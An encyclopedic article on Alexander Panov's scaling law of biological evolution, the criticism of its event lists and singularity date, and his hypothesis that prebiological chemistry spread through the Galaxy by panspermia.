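# Alexander Panov's scaling law of biological evolution and his hypothesis of a galaxy-wide origin of life

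## The 2005 paper and the pattern it finds in Earth's history

Alexander Panov's scaling law of biological evolution is the claim that the history of life on Earth, with human history as its latest part, divides into phases, each about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Panov, a Moscow physicist, published it in the journal *Advances in Space Research* as *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005). He used the law to estimate how long chemistry took to produce the first living things, which nobody can yet work out from theory or experiment. Extending the pattern back one phase, he estimated that this chemistry began about 10 billion years ago, long before the Earth formed, while keeping the date for the appearance of life on Earth at about 4 billion years ago. He inferred that the chemistry had developed across the whole Galaxy as one connected process.

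Prebiological evolution is the chemical development from simple molecules to the first living things. Panspermia is the transfer of life from one planet or star system to another, for instance inside a meteorite.

Panov works at Moscow State University's Skobeltsyn Institute of Nuclear Physics, mostly on cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space. According to the biographical note in All Andorra's interview *The formation of coherent quantum mechanics in curved space time*, he has also worked since 2002 on the origin of life and on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and he heads the SETI centre attached to the Russian Academy of Sciences' astronomy council. He relied on palaeontologists, encyclopaedias and historians for the dates in his paper.

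### The nineteen turning points

Panov treats the biosphere and civilisation as one continuous system and calls its turning points biospheric revolutions, or phase transitions. He lists 19, numbered from 0. The list starts with the origin of life and the oxygen crisis, when cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to most other microbes of the time. It continues with the Cambrian explosion of animal forms; the rise of reptiles, mammals and apes; several stages of stone toolmaking; and farming, cities and empires. It ends with the information revolution, which Panov dates to 1950.

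He admits that there is "no exact method" for choosing such events and offers the list as a hypothesis for discussion. He adds that each date could move by up to 30% of its distance from the present without harming the analysis. He took his criteria from Akop Nazaretyan, a scholar of Big History (the study of cosmic, biological and human history as a single story). In *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз*, Tsirel (Цирель, 2020) quotes a letter in which Panov set them out. A phase transition has to overcome a global crisis that the dominant form of life or production brought on itself, as microbes did by releasing oxygen, so a crisis caused by a stray meteorite does not count. The form that replaces the dominant one must already exist on the margins, and the old form must survive afterwards in a smaller role.

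Others had noticed the acceleration before him. Graeme Snooks, an Australian economist and historian, proposed in 1996 that life speeds up by a factor of 3. The physicist Sergei Kapitza, who modelled world population, gave 2.5 to 3.0 for the 4 to 5 million years since the first hominids. The historian Igor Diakonov gave no figure, but wrote in 1994 that social change had accelerated exponentially since farming began and pointed to a "singularity of history" in the near future. Panov presents his value as a more precise confirmation of theirs.

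The dates confirm the acceleration less strongly than they seem to, because many of them come from the historian Diakonov, who already saw acceleration in his own division of history. Panov took the human part of his list from the periodisations of Diakonov and Kapitza, and cites Diakonov for all seven entries from farming onwards.

### The formula and the fit

Panov's formula is a geometric progression:

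tₙ = t* − T/aⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of turning point number n, and T is the length of the whole period. The acceleration factor, a, is the number by which each phase shortens. The phases shrink to zero length at t*, which Panov calls the singularity of evolution. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

log(t* − tₙ) = log T − n log a

If the law holds, plotting each event's number against the logarithm of its distance in time from t* should give a straight line, and a can be calculated from the slope. Panov adjusted a, T and t* to get the best fit, and obtained a = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. The table compares his dates with those the formula gives for T = 4 billion years and a = 2.67.

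| n | Turning point | Panov's date | Date from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion years ago |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 570 million | 561 million |
| 3 | Rise of reptiles | 235 million | 210 million |
| 4 | Rise of mammals | 66 million | 79 million |
| 5 | Spread of apes | 24 million | 29 million |
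| 6 | First hominids | 4–5 million | 11 million |
| 7 | First stone tools | 1.5–2 million | 4.1 million |
| 8 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000 | 1.5 million |
| 9 | Standardised stone tools | 400,000 | 580,000 |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture | 100,000–150,000 | 217,000 |
| 11 | Upper Palaeolithic | 40,000 | 81,000 |
| 12 | Farming | 9,000–12,000 | 30,000 |
| 13 | Cities and states | 4000–3000 BC | 9400 BC |
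| 14 | Iron Age empires | 750 BC | 2270 BC |
| 15 | Middle Ages | AD 500 | AD 400 |
| 16 | First industrial revolution, printing | 1500 | 1400 |
| 17 | Steam and electricity | 1830 | 1780 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | 1920 |

The oldest entries agree closely with the formula. From the first hominids on, its dates are too early, by a factor of nearly three for farming. Much of this error comes from fixing T at 4 billion years, which Panov's own fit does not do. A least-squares line through the 19 dates, with t* held at 2004, gives a T of about 3.2 billion years and a = 2.73, and every event then lies within a factor of two of the line. This fit is a recalculation from Panov's list, and the result falls within his margin of error. Panov calls the formula a description of facts, not a theory of evolution, and warns against using it for serious prediction far into the future or the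 distant past.

### How much the choice of events decides

The value of a depends largely on how many events Panov chose, as some further arithmetic, also absent from his paper, shows. The first of his 19 events is 4 billion years before 2004 and the last is 54 years before it. They are 18 steps apart, so the average step must divide the time remaining until 2004 by (4 billion / 54)^(1/18), or about 2.74, wherever the 17 events in between fall. Ten events over the same span would give nine steps and a factor of about 7.5. Nothing in biology or history makes 19 the correct number, and the ± 0.15 on Panov's factor of 2.67 describes only the scatter for that choice of events.

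The end points don't determine how evenly the events between them are spaced, though, and that evenness needs an explanation. Panov's events typically stray from the best-fitting line by a factor of about 1.4. Seventeen dates scattered at random on a logarithmic time scale between the same end points would typically stray by a factor of about 3. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the regular spacing, which probably comes from history itself or from how people pick events.

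Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow social scientist who models long-run history, has made the fullest case that the pattern reflects history itself. Korotayev (2018) recalls in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that he had "serious doubts" about such lists because of how their compilers chose, described and dated the events. Comparing Panov's list with a second one changed his mind. Theodore Modis, working in Geneva, had compiled 27 "canonical milestones" from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil used in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work, and the original Russian version of Panov's list shares no source with Modis's. The entries also differ considerably. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones, including the first flowering plants, while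 Panov has seven.

Korotayev turned each gap between events into a rate, by dividing one by the number of years to the next event, and fitted a hyperbola to the rates:

rate = C / (t* − t)

Unlike an exponential curve, a hyperbola of this kind reaches infinity at a definite date. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, Korotayev found C = 2.054 and a singularity in 2029; for Panov's, he found C = 1.886 and 2027. The R² values, which measure the share of variation a curve explains, were 0.9989 and 0.9991 respectively. When he republished the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev 2025), an exponential curve fitted to the Modis–Kurzweil list had an R² of only 0.2755. He regards the match between the two lists as evidence of a genuine law of planetary evolution.

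The hyperbola is less of a separate finding than it seems, because any geometric progression produces one. If an event lies x years before t*, the gap to the next event is x(1 − 1/a), so the rate is a/(a − 1) divided by x. The numerator varies little between lists. It is 1.6 when a is 2.67 and 1.9 when a is 2.1, and the end points and length of Modis's list imply an a of roughly 2.1. A very high R² is also easy to get. When a is 2.67, the gap after an event is 63% of that event's distance from the singularity, so the graph plots a quantity against something close to its own reciprocal, over nearly eight orders of magnitude.

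Tsirel, of the St Petersburg Mining Institute, tested this and directed the criticism at Kurzweil, Modis and Panov by name. Halving or doubling the number of events changes only the constant, not the shape of the curve. Tsirel then made up random lists. The ratio between neighbouring gaps ran from 1.45 to 10.25 in one list and from 1.26 to 13.86 in another, without noticeably affecting the exponent or worsening the fit. Even a list in which some gaps grew longer towards the present kept an exponent close to one, with a slightly worse fit.

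This result rules out R² as evidence, but the random lists were much less regular than Panov's, so they do not explain why his events scatter so little around the logarithmic line. Tsirel suggests a psychological explanation. People need a difference of about 2.5 to 3 times before they confidently judge two sizes to be of different orders, and geologists often use progressions with steps of 2.5 to 4 when they rank rock structures. Panov, and Diakonov before him, may have spaced their events this way without noticing. Someone with that habit would pass over a candidate event too close to its neighbour and look harder for one to fill a wide gap.

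This remains a conjecture because Tsirel offers no experiment on people who compile such lists. The factor of about 2.1 for Modis's list is also below the proposed range. But Panov's criteria leave plenty of room for the habit. Tsirel admires the criteria but doubts that the events meet them, because the claim that the old leader caused its own crisis is at best a plausible hypothesis for every event on the list. The rise of the mammals is a difficult case, since Modis's entry for the extinction of the dinosaurs includes an asteroid collision.

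A better test would use dates compiled for another purpose. Tsirel tried the standard geological time scale, whose divisions rest mainly on fossils. The pace is roughly constant from the Cambrian to the Jurassic, and the periods then shorten in something like a geometric progression from the Cretaceous to the present. This scale has its own bias, because geologists tend to prefer divisions of comparable length, and Tsirel does not insist that it tracks evolution any better than the hyperbola does. Still, changing the list removes the steady acceleration from several hundred million years of animal life. Tsirel accepts that biological and social evolution have sped up unevenly, but thinks that the lists exaggerate the acceleration by counting small recent changes as equal to huge early ones. Panov, for example, gives the beginning of the Middle Ages the same weight as the Cambrian explosion.

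Big History scholars themselves disagree on this. Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, reviews a volume that Korotayev edited with David LePoire. In that volume, Snooks, whom Panov cites as a forerunner, argues that the true long-run trend is exponential, and Modis suggests that forecasting a singularity is "pure speculation". Korotayev answers the objection about perception in the closing chapters, and Harper finds the answer convincing.

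In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) propose a mechanism for the pattern, in which new things arise as combinations of existing ones. The more elements a system has, the more combinations become possible, and if longer combinations succeed less often by a constant factor, the rate of innovation follows the same hyperbola. They fit the model's one shape parameter separately to each list, getting 0.670 for Modis's and 0.837 for Panov's. The model would help explain the pattern if it is real, but it can't be used to test whether the pattern is real, because it takes the two lists as its data.

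### The singularity date

Panov's window of 2004 ± 15 years ended in 2019. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many turning points before t*, and with the table's values the next three would fall in about 1972, 1992 and 2000. Panov never expected that. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, Panov (2015) calls the singularity "only a mathematical artifact" and says it indicates that a law which held for 4 billion years must give way to another. He also describes it there as "not a single point in time" but a period covering roughly the first half of this century. Bellina and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the mathematics. Their equation gives infinite values only when they treat time as continuous. The step-by-step version, which suits countable events better, grows explosively but stays finite at every date.

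The date is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Korotayev got 2027 from nearly the same events that had given Panov 2004. He used the slightly different dates in Panov's Russian-language version and included a twentieth event from that version, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Only the latest events can fix t*, since moving it by twenty years makes almost no difference to the fit for an event a million years ago. In Korotayev's fit, the 41 years from 1950 to 1991 are multiplied by his constant of 1.886 to give 77 years, which are added to 1950 to reach 2027.

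Korotayev does not expect an explosion of technology in that year either. He reads the date as a sign of an inflection, after which evolution slows down, and thinks the slowing began decades ago. He compares this to world population, which followed a hyperbola so closely that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated it to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s.

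Other selections of events move the date much further. In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues place the singularity no more than a few decades away, or consider that humanity has already entered a prolonged "zone of singularity". The same introduction summarises a study by Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev that fits a hyperbola to technological transitions over the past 40,000 years, with an R² of 0.99, and puts the singularity in the early twenty-second century.

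## Extending the pattern back before the Earth formed

Panov's series of turning points starts with the origin of life, about 4 billion years ago. To estimate how long the preceding chemistry took, he added one earlier phase. He explained his reasoning in *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-consistent Galaxy Origin of Life* (Panov, 2011). Simple cells evolved slowly for 2 to 3 billion years, mammals changed much faster, and civilisation has changed faster still, so he concluded that more highly organised systems evolve faster. Any chemical system that is not yet alive is less organised than the simplest cell. If chemistry and life form one continuous process, the chemical stage should therefore have been slower than the slowest stage of life.

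This argument gives only a direction, so to estimate a duration Panov also had to assume that prebiological evolution was one phase of the same geometric progression as the later turning points. He calculated its length in two ways. On his dates, the first phase of life, from its origin to the oxygen crisis, lasted 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 billion years, and multiplying by 2.67 gives 6.7 billion years for the phase before it. His second method, which he considered more rigorous, extends the line fitted to all 19 events and gives 5.5 billion years. The refitted line described earlier, with T = 3.2 billion years and a = 2.73, gives the same figure, because the phase before the first one lasts T(a − 1), or 3.2 × 1.73 billion years.

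Panov settled on 5 to 7 billion years for the chemical evolution that preceded life. Adding the middle of that range to the age of life on Earth puts the start of this chemistry at about 10 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth.

### The hockey stick and the Galaxy's disc

Panov gives an upper limit of 0.2 billion years for chemical evolution on the Earth, from 4.1 to 3.9 billion years ago, citing the chemist Leslie Orgel's article *The origin of life* (1998). On Panov's logarithmic graph, the points climb steadily towards the past. A chemical phase of only 0.2 billion years would put the next point almost level with the origin of life, bending the line sharply. To remove the bend, Panov proposed that the chemical phase took about 6 billion years on Earth-like planets around stars much older than the Sun, and that life then reached the Earth by panspermia.

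The bend is an anomaly only if the scaling law should also cover the chemistry that preceded life. A law that applied only to living things and their societies would also break off at the origin of life. Orgel did not think anyone could calculate the time required. He wrote that we do not understand the steps from the early Earth to the RNA world, a proposed stage at which RNA did the work that DNA and proteins do now. Panov's extrapolation is an attempt to get round this difficulty, and Orgel wrote that such attempts misunderstand the problem.

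Panov found some support in the age of the Galaxy's disc, the flat, rotating part that contains the Sun. Disc stars are rich in the heavy elements that Earth-like planets need, and the disc formed at almost the same time as his extrapolated start. He inferred that the chemistry began on the first Earth-like planets, and that life on Earth may be near the forefront of evolution in the Galaxy. The match in dates removes one objection, since the hypothesis would fail if the chemistry had to start long before suitable planets existed. But the hypothesis still requires the chemistry to have begun as soon as such planets formed.

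### Galimov's shorter timescale

The Moscow geochemist Erik Galimov also treated chemistry, the origin of life and later evolution as one continuous process, but he expected the chemistry to be quick. His theory gives no definite duration, but Panov reports Galimov's personal opinion, from a 2001 book, that the chemical stage may have taken a few million years.

Galimov (2009), *Conditions for the Emergence of Life on Earth*, places the chemical stage on the early Earth. Galimov thought that life began with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in all living cells. ATP has two organic parts, adenine, which can form from hydrogen cyanide, and ribose, which can form from formaldehyde. Hydrogen cyanide and formaldehyde react with each other, so he proposed that adenine formed in an atmosphere of methane and ammonia, and ribose in pools of water. He argued that the Earth could have had such an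 atmosphere for its first few hundred million years, and that the chemical stage was complete by the time conditions changed, about 4 billion years ago.

In *Concept of Sustained Ordering and an ATP-related Mechanism of Life's Origin*, Galimov (2009) argued that order grows most efficiently when existing structures combine, which allows evolution to advance in jumps, so continuity does not determine its pace. Panov's premise about organisation is also incomplete, because the time needed to reach the first cell depends on the amount of change required as well as its speed, and nobody knows how much change separates simple molecules from that cell. If the amount was small, slow chemistry could still have produced the cell early.

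Panov called this extrapolation "a simple induction" and its result a hypothesis. His warning against using the formula for the distant past also applies here, since he extends a series covering 4 billion years to 10 billion.

### How far the estimate can move

The table shows how the estimate changes when one assumption is varied at a time. Apart from Panov's two results in the first two rows, the figures are new calculations from his formula and list. Each row's starting date is the duration of the chemistry plus 4 billion years.

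| Assumption | Length of the chemistry (billion years) | Start (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's first phase × 2.67 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| Panov's fitted line | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Two phases before life instead of one | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Oxygen crisis 2.4 billion years ago, first phase × 2.67 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Oxygen crisis 2.4 billion years ago, line refitted | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 events over the same span | 26 | 30 |
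| 37 events over the same span | 2.6 | 6.6 |

A second step back causes the most serious problem, because it lands 4 × 2.67² = 28.5 billion years ago and the universe is only 13.8 billion years old. Panov reworked the argument in a 2015 article with the same title as the 2011 one, starting from a first phase of 2.4 billion years and getting 6.4 billion for the chemistry. He added that this was a lower limit, since prebiological evolution "can consist of many phases". His own progression rules that out, because a second prebiological phase would have lasted about 18 billion years. The progression must therefore fail somewhere before life, and nothing in the fit shows that it fails one phase before life rather than at the origin of life itself.

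Panov has since described such a break, without specifying when it occurred. In *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Panov, LePoire and Korotayev divide the history of the universe into two arms. Development slowed down in the first, from the Big Bang to galaxies, stars and planets, and sped up only in the second, the evolution of complexity. Panov's extrapolation holds only if prebiological chemistry belongs to the second arm, and the fitted dates give no evidence on whether it does.

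The estimate also depends on the date of the oxygen crisis. Panov puts it at 1.5 billion years ago, but geologists usually date the first lasting rise of oxygen in the air to about 2.4 billion years ago. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis is older still. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) reports that most of the geological evidence puts its appearance at 3.2 to 2.8 billion years ago. Moving the crisis to 2.4 billion years ago shortens the first phase to 1.6 billion years and lowers the estimate to 4.3 billion. Refitting the whole line instead raises the estimate, because an older second event tilts the line upwards at its old end. Panov could defend the later date, since his entry also covers the replacement of the old microbes by eukaryotes, the cells with a nucleus from which plants and animals descend. The estimate then depends on which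 part of a very long change counts as the turning point.

The number of events on the list changes a, and therefore the length of the phase before life. Ten events spread evenly between Panov's first and last would give a phase of 26 billion years, which is impossible. Thirty-seven would give 2.6 billion, because the longer list splits each of Panov's phases in two. Someone who used that list and allowed two chemical phases would get 6.9 billion years in total, close to Panov's answer. The figure therefore depends on the assumption that chemical evolution took exactly one step on a particular list.

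The conclusion that the pattern began before the Earth formed is more robust than the figure of 5 to 7 billion years. Assuming one phase before life, the list would need more than 150 events to put the start within the Earth's lifetime. But this conclusion holds only if the chemistry before life followed the same scaling law, which is disputed. Reasonable changes to the calculation move the start by more than a billion years, which weakens the match with the age of the Galaxy's disc.

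### A clock based on genome size

Alexei Sharov, a geneticist at the US National Institute on Aging, reached almost the same date from different data. In Sharov (2006), *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, he measured complexity by the length of DNA that has a function, leaving out repeated copies. He had five data points:

- the first prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus), with 500,000 base pairs, the units of DNA, 3.5 billion years ago;
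- the first eukaryotes, with 2.9 million, about 2 billion years ago;
- worms, with roughly 73 million, 1 billion years ago;
- fish, with roughly 130 million, 500 million years ago;
- mammals, with 480 million, close to the present.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits these points well (R² = 0.97) and corresponds to 7.8-fold growth every billion years. Sharov extended the line back to a single base pair, which it reaches about 10 billion years ago. When he varied the two oldest and least certain points, the estimate ranged from 7 to 13 billion years. He saw reasons to expect steady proportional growth. For instance, new genes usually arise from copies of old ones, so a larger genome has more raw material.

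Sharov's 10 billion years is the age of life itself, while Panov's is the age of the chemistry that led to it. Their curves also differ, because on Sharov's, complexity multiplies by the same factor every billion years and there is no singularity. But Sharov made an argument similar to Panov's hockey stick. He wrote that if life began on Earth, the genome grew by five orders of magnitude in a few hundred million years and then by only three in the next 3.5 billion.

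The journal published Sharov's paper with three referees' reports and his replies. The referees do not mention Panov's law.

Eugene Koonin, who studies the evolution of genomes, objected that the line treats prokaryotes and eukaryotes as a single trend. For the first 1.5 to 2 billion years all life was prokaryotic, and Koonin knew of no evidence that the largest prokaryotic genomes grew then or later. He thought complexity rose explosively at first, levelled off, and rose again when eukaryotes appeared. He took an origin on Earth about 4 billion years ago as the default hypothesis, though he did not rule out panspermia. Sharov replied that there was no evidence for the early explosion. He estimated that the genomes of archaea and bacteria, the two main groups of prokaryotes, had grown by factors of only 1.9 and 2.5 per billion years. If prokaryotic genomes had always grown that slowly, life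 would be even older than 10 billion years.

Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had used, called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data". He wrote that four of his own marathon times fell neatly on a declining line, but that he was not foolish enough to use them to predict when he would break the world record. He expected major reorganisations, such as the step from single cells to many-celled bodies, to change the growth rate. He also thought it inconceivable that life began with just a few nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, so he argued that the curve must start with a jump of unknown size. Sharov responded by adding a longer argument that heredity could have begun with single coding molecules and grown gradually. This is possible, but the five data points can't confirm it, because the smallest is already half a million base pairs.

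Arcady Mushegian, the third referee, accepted that early life had "precious little time" to become complex. But he saw no striking argument for panspermia in the paper, and thought the question was whether panspermia explained the puzzle better than a period of faster evolution. He also told Sharov to use the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all present-day cells descend, and cited estimates that it had 600 to 1,000 genes. Sharov answered that he had used only existing genomes and wanted a conservative estimate.

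Mushegian's suggestion is a useful test now that there is a newer reconstruction of that ancestor. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from the genes of 700 living species of archaea and bacteria. They estimate that the ancestor lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had a genome of about 2.75 million base pairs, which coded for about 2,600 proteins. It was as complex as many modern bacteria and had an early immune system against viruses.

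Sharov's line gives only about 80,000 base pairs for that date, about 34 times too few. Replacing his prokaryote point with the new estimate and refitting the line moves the origin of life to about 15 billion years ago, before the Big Bang. (Both figures are recalculations from his data.) The new estimate is almost equal to Sharov's figure for the first eukaryotes, which appeared 2 billion years later. This long standstill, which Koonin described, counts heavily against a constant growth rate.

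Sharov had defended the constant rate again before this estimate appeared, in *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013), which put the origin of life at 9.7 ± 2.5 billion years ago, with complexity doubling every 376 million years. (The 7.8-fold growth in the earlier paper is equivalent to a doubling every 340 million years.) Sharov and Gordon accepted that evolution proceeds in bursts, but argued that the bursts last millions of years and mostly alter the forms of bodies, while functions accumulate by trial and error over billions of years. They thought the first systems would have evolved even more slowly because they lacked a basic metabolism and an accurate way of copying molecules. They also cite another measure of complexity that dates the origin of life to only 5 or 6 billion years ago, which is still before the Earth formed, so the estimated date depends heavily on the measure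 used.

### How early and how fast life arose

The date of 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33 billion) comes from a molecular clock, which converts genetic differences into time. Moody and colleagues used genes that had duplicated before the common ancestor lived. Both copies record the same later splits between species, so each fossil date can calibrate the clock twice. Some earlier studies had assumed that no life could have survived a heavy asteroid bombardment of the Earth 3.9 to 3.7 billion years ago. Moody and colleagues dropped this assumption because the evidence for the bombardment comes from the Moon and is now in doubt.

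Their date is earlier than the window of 4.1 to 3.9 billion years ago that Panov took from Orgel, but it still leaves about 0.2 billion years, because oceans existed by 4.4 billion years ago. The common ancestor had already evolved far beyond the first living thing. Direct traces of life are younger. The oldest widely cited fossils are 3.7 billion years old, and a possible chemical trace of life in a zircon crystal is 4.1 billion years old. Westall warns that nonliving processes can also influence such chemical signs.

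Life's early start on Earth does not by itself show that life forms easily, because observers would find an early start on their own planet in any case if intelligence takes long enough to evolve. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, give the example of a planet 4.5 billion years old on which evolution from the simplest organisms to intelligence needs 3.5 billion years. Life there must start within the first billion years for intelligent observers to exist by now, even if life almost never arises.

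They measured how much evidence life's early start still provides by comparing the longest delay that would have left time for us to evolve with the actual delay before life began. In their optimistic case these are 3.0 and 0.2 billion years, so the evidence favours a high rate of origin over a very low one by 15 to 1. In their conservative cases the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, which is practically no evidence.

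The new date for the common ancestor strengthens the case for fast chemistry. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for the effect that Spiegel and Turner described and derives a formula for the lowest possible odds in favour of a rapid origin:

odds = T / 2t

Here T is how long the Earth can support life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time from the first oceans to the first sign of life. (This T is not the one in Panov's formula.) The fossils give odds of nearly 4 to 1 and the zircon nearly 9 to 1. The common ancestor, with t at 0.2 billion years, gives 13 to 1, above the usual 10 to 1 threshold for strong evidence. Kipping cautions that the ancestor's date is a recent estimate that may not hold, and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

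Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give less weight to life's early start. They assume that life took 0.5 billion years to appear and conclude that it may still be extremely rare. If life had 10 billion years in which to arise, their formula makes the evidence only about seven times as probable under the best-fitting rate as under a very low one. With Kipping's 0.2 billion years, the factor would be about 18. (Both factors are calculated here from the formula.) Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the dates. With either factor, someone who began by thinking a slow origin a thousand times more likely would still favour it.

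These studies compare fast and slow chemistry on Earth. Kipping assumes in the main calculation that life began here, and Brewer and colleagues leave panspermia aside. Panov's hypothesis combines slow chemistry elsewhere with delivery to the Earth. If organisms were already reaching planets often when the Earth cooled, life would have appeared here soon after the oceans, however long the chemistry had taken. Fast local chemistry would also have produced life early. The early date is therefore evidence against slow chemistry confined to the Earth, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations.

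The complexity of the common ancestor doesn't decide between them either, because both a bacterium that arrived ready-made and rapid evolution in the first few hundred million years would explain it. The molecular clock doesn't help, because Moody and colleagues capped the ancestor's age at the impact that formed the Moon, about 4.5 billion years ago. That limit is sensible if life began on Earth, but it rules out an older ancestor from the start.

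The delivery of life from space explains its early start on Earth only if arrivals were frequent. Kipping estimates that an object from another star system hits the Earth about once in 200 million years, so nearly all such objects would have had to carry life, which he considers implausible.

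## How the chemistry of life could spread through the Galaxy

By Panov's extrapolation, prebiological chemistry needs about 6 billion years on a single planet. He estimated in 2005 that its products would spread through the Galaxy in about 0.2 billion years, and his later simulations gave 0.2 to 0.3 billion. If these figures are right, products from elsewhere would reach every planet long before its own chemistry was complete. No planet would then evolve alone, which is why Panov argues for a galaxy-wide origin of life.

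### From one planet to all of them

Panov's scenario begins in a Galaxy without life. By chance, a stable chemical system forms on one planet. His example is an autocatalytic chain, a series of reactions whose products speed up the reactions that make them. Some of this material escapes into space and lands on planets where chemistry is less advanced. There it displaces the local systems, spreads over the surface within a few thousand years and escapes again. Within 200 to 300 million years, every suitable planet has it.

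The next improvement can appear on any of these planets and spreads in the same way. Each round is short compared with 6 billion years, so the planets develop nearly together, and life appears on all of them within about 0.2 to 0.3 billion years. It has the same basic molecules and the same chirality, or handedness, everywhere. Amino acids and sugars come in mirror-image forms, and life on Earth uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Panov calls this a self-consistent galactic origin of life. He compares it to a phase transition, such as the change that makes a whole piece of iron magnetic as it cools. He argues that life could no longer arise from chemistry anywhere afterwards, because life from other planets would reach each new planet first.

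Panov's simpler idea is that life reached the Earth fully formed from older planets, which doesn't require partly developed chemistry to survive a journey or win a competition. He extends this idea to a galaxy-wide origin of life by arguing that if organisms can travel between stars, chemical systems should travel more easily, because radiation, cold and vacuum harm them less.

If life appeared throughout the Galaxy about 4 billion years ago, it is a coincidence that this happened within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable. Life may instead have appeared elsewhere much earlier and reached the Earth about 4 billion years ago, but in that case Panov's series of turning points starts from the wrong event.

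### A wave through the disc

In 2005 Panov relied on the rotation of the Galaxy's disc to spread the chemistry of life. Stars near the centre complete an orbit sooner than stars further out, so rotation stretches any patch of material into a long spiral. But rotation alone can't spread material across the whole disc, because it doesn't move material inwards or outwards.

Panov's 2015 version adds the random motion of stars, which drift past their neighbours at about 30 km/s. When the star of an infected planet passes near another star, it can pass the chemistry on, and the second star carries it in a new direction. Every infected planet becomes a full source, so the infection spreads at a constant speed without thinning out, as an epidemic does. In Panov's model, the wave of infection moved at 30 km/s through the rotating disc, and every point it reached sent out a new wave. The infection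 filled 70% of the Galaxy in about 300 million years and practically all of it in two galactic years, or 432 million years.

The scale is right, because at 30 km/s the wave covers one light year in 10,000 years and 30,000 light years in 300 million. The disc is roughly 100,000 light years across, so crossing it in a straight line would take a billion years. But a wave that started at the Sun's distance from the centre, about 27,000 light years, would reach both the centre and the outer disc within 300 million years, and the Galaxy's rotation would carry it round to the far side.

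However, Panov chose the speed of the spread as an input to the simulation. He set it equal to the speed of the stars, which assumes that infected planets pass the chemistry on at almost every opportunity. For that to happen, enough material must escape from a planet, survive the flight, hit another planet and take over there. In the 2005 and 2015 articles, Panov calculates none of these steps and argues only that the material could survive. His argument is reasonable for single molecules, but an autocatalytic chain needs several kinds of molecule to arrive together, in water, and in high enough concentrations to react. To win the competition that Panov describes, the chain must also copy itself accurately enough to keep its advantage.

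Lin and Loeb (2015), in *Statistical Signatures of Panspermia in Exoplanet Surveys*, also found a phase transition. They placed habitable star systems on a grid, let life start at a few random points and had it spread to neighbouring points at each step. Bubbles of inhabited systems grew and merged, so most systems acquired life at nearly the same time. This supports Panov's reasoning about synchronisation. But the result depends on Lin and Loeb's assumption of at least one transfer per star system on average, and they did not calculate whether real systems achieve that.

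Their time scale is also much longer. They estimate that life spreading at 10 km/s needs several billion years to cross the Galaxy, and that the whole transition could take about as long as the age of the universe. The Galaxy's rotation does not necessarily shorten this, because it tears large bubbles apart within about 100 million years, and where inhabited systems are sparse, the fragments have to start growing again. If life spreads much more slowly than the stars drift, a bubble's radius grows only with the square root of time, so doubling the distance takes four times as long. Panov's argument would still hold if the wave were three times slower than his, but a transfer time of several billion years would be as long as the chemistry itself, and the planets would no longer stay synchronized.

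### What could carry it

Dust is the lightest carrier. Bochkarev (2017), in *Limits on panspermia*, derived limits on how far it could spread life. Osmanov (2024), in *The possibility of panspermia in the deep cosmos*, calculated how individual grains move. Incoming space dust knocks grains out of a planet's upper atmosphere, starlight pushes them out of the planetary system, and interstellar gas gradually slows them. In 5 billion years, grains with radii of 0.3 to 1 micrometre travel 260 to 650 light years. Bacteria could survive ultraviolet light for about 10 million years inside the largest grains, long enough to travel 140 light years, but for just over a year inside the smallest.

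A grain therefore covers less than 1% of the disc's width. Osmanov concludes that planetary dust fills the whole Galaxy, but he assumes many source planets, whereas Panov's hypothesis requires one planet's chemistry to reach all the others by passing from planet to planet. With hops of 140 light years every 10 million years, dust would need about 2.1 billion years to cover 30,000 light years, even if every planet passed the chemistry on immediately. Shorter hops would be faster because the grains slow down as they travel, and the stars' own drift would also help. Osmanov finds that dense gas clouds trap the grains, which would hinder the spread.

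Larger bodies protect their contents better. Kakharov and Loeb (2026), in *Galactic panspermia by interstellar objects*, studied comets and asteroids that escape from one planetary system and pass through others, as three known objects have passed through ours. They simulated a large random sample of such bodies and multiplied the chances of each step from launch to landing. For rock that an impact has knocked off an inhabited planet, they estimate a 4.4% chance that at least one very resistant frozen cell survives for 100 million years, and about a one in ten million chance that one survives for a billion. Burying the cells deeper doesn't remove this limit, because the rock itself is slightly radioactive. A hardy organism could therefore survive a flight lasting a good part of Panov's transfer time, but most flights are longer, averaging 3.3 billion years in this part of the model.

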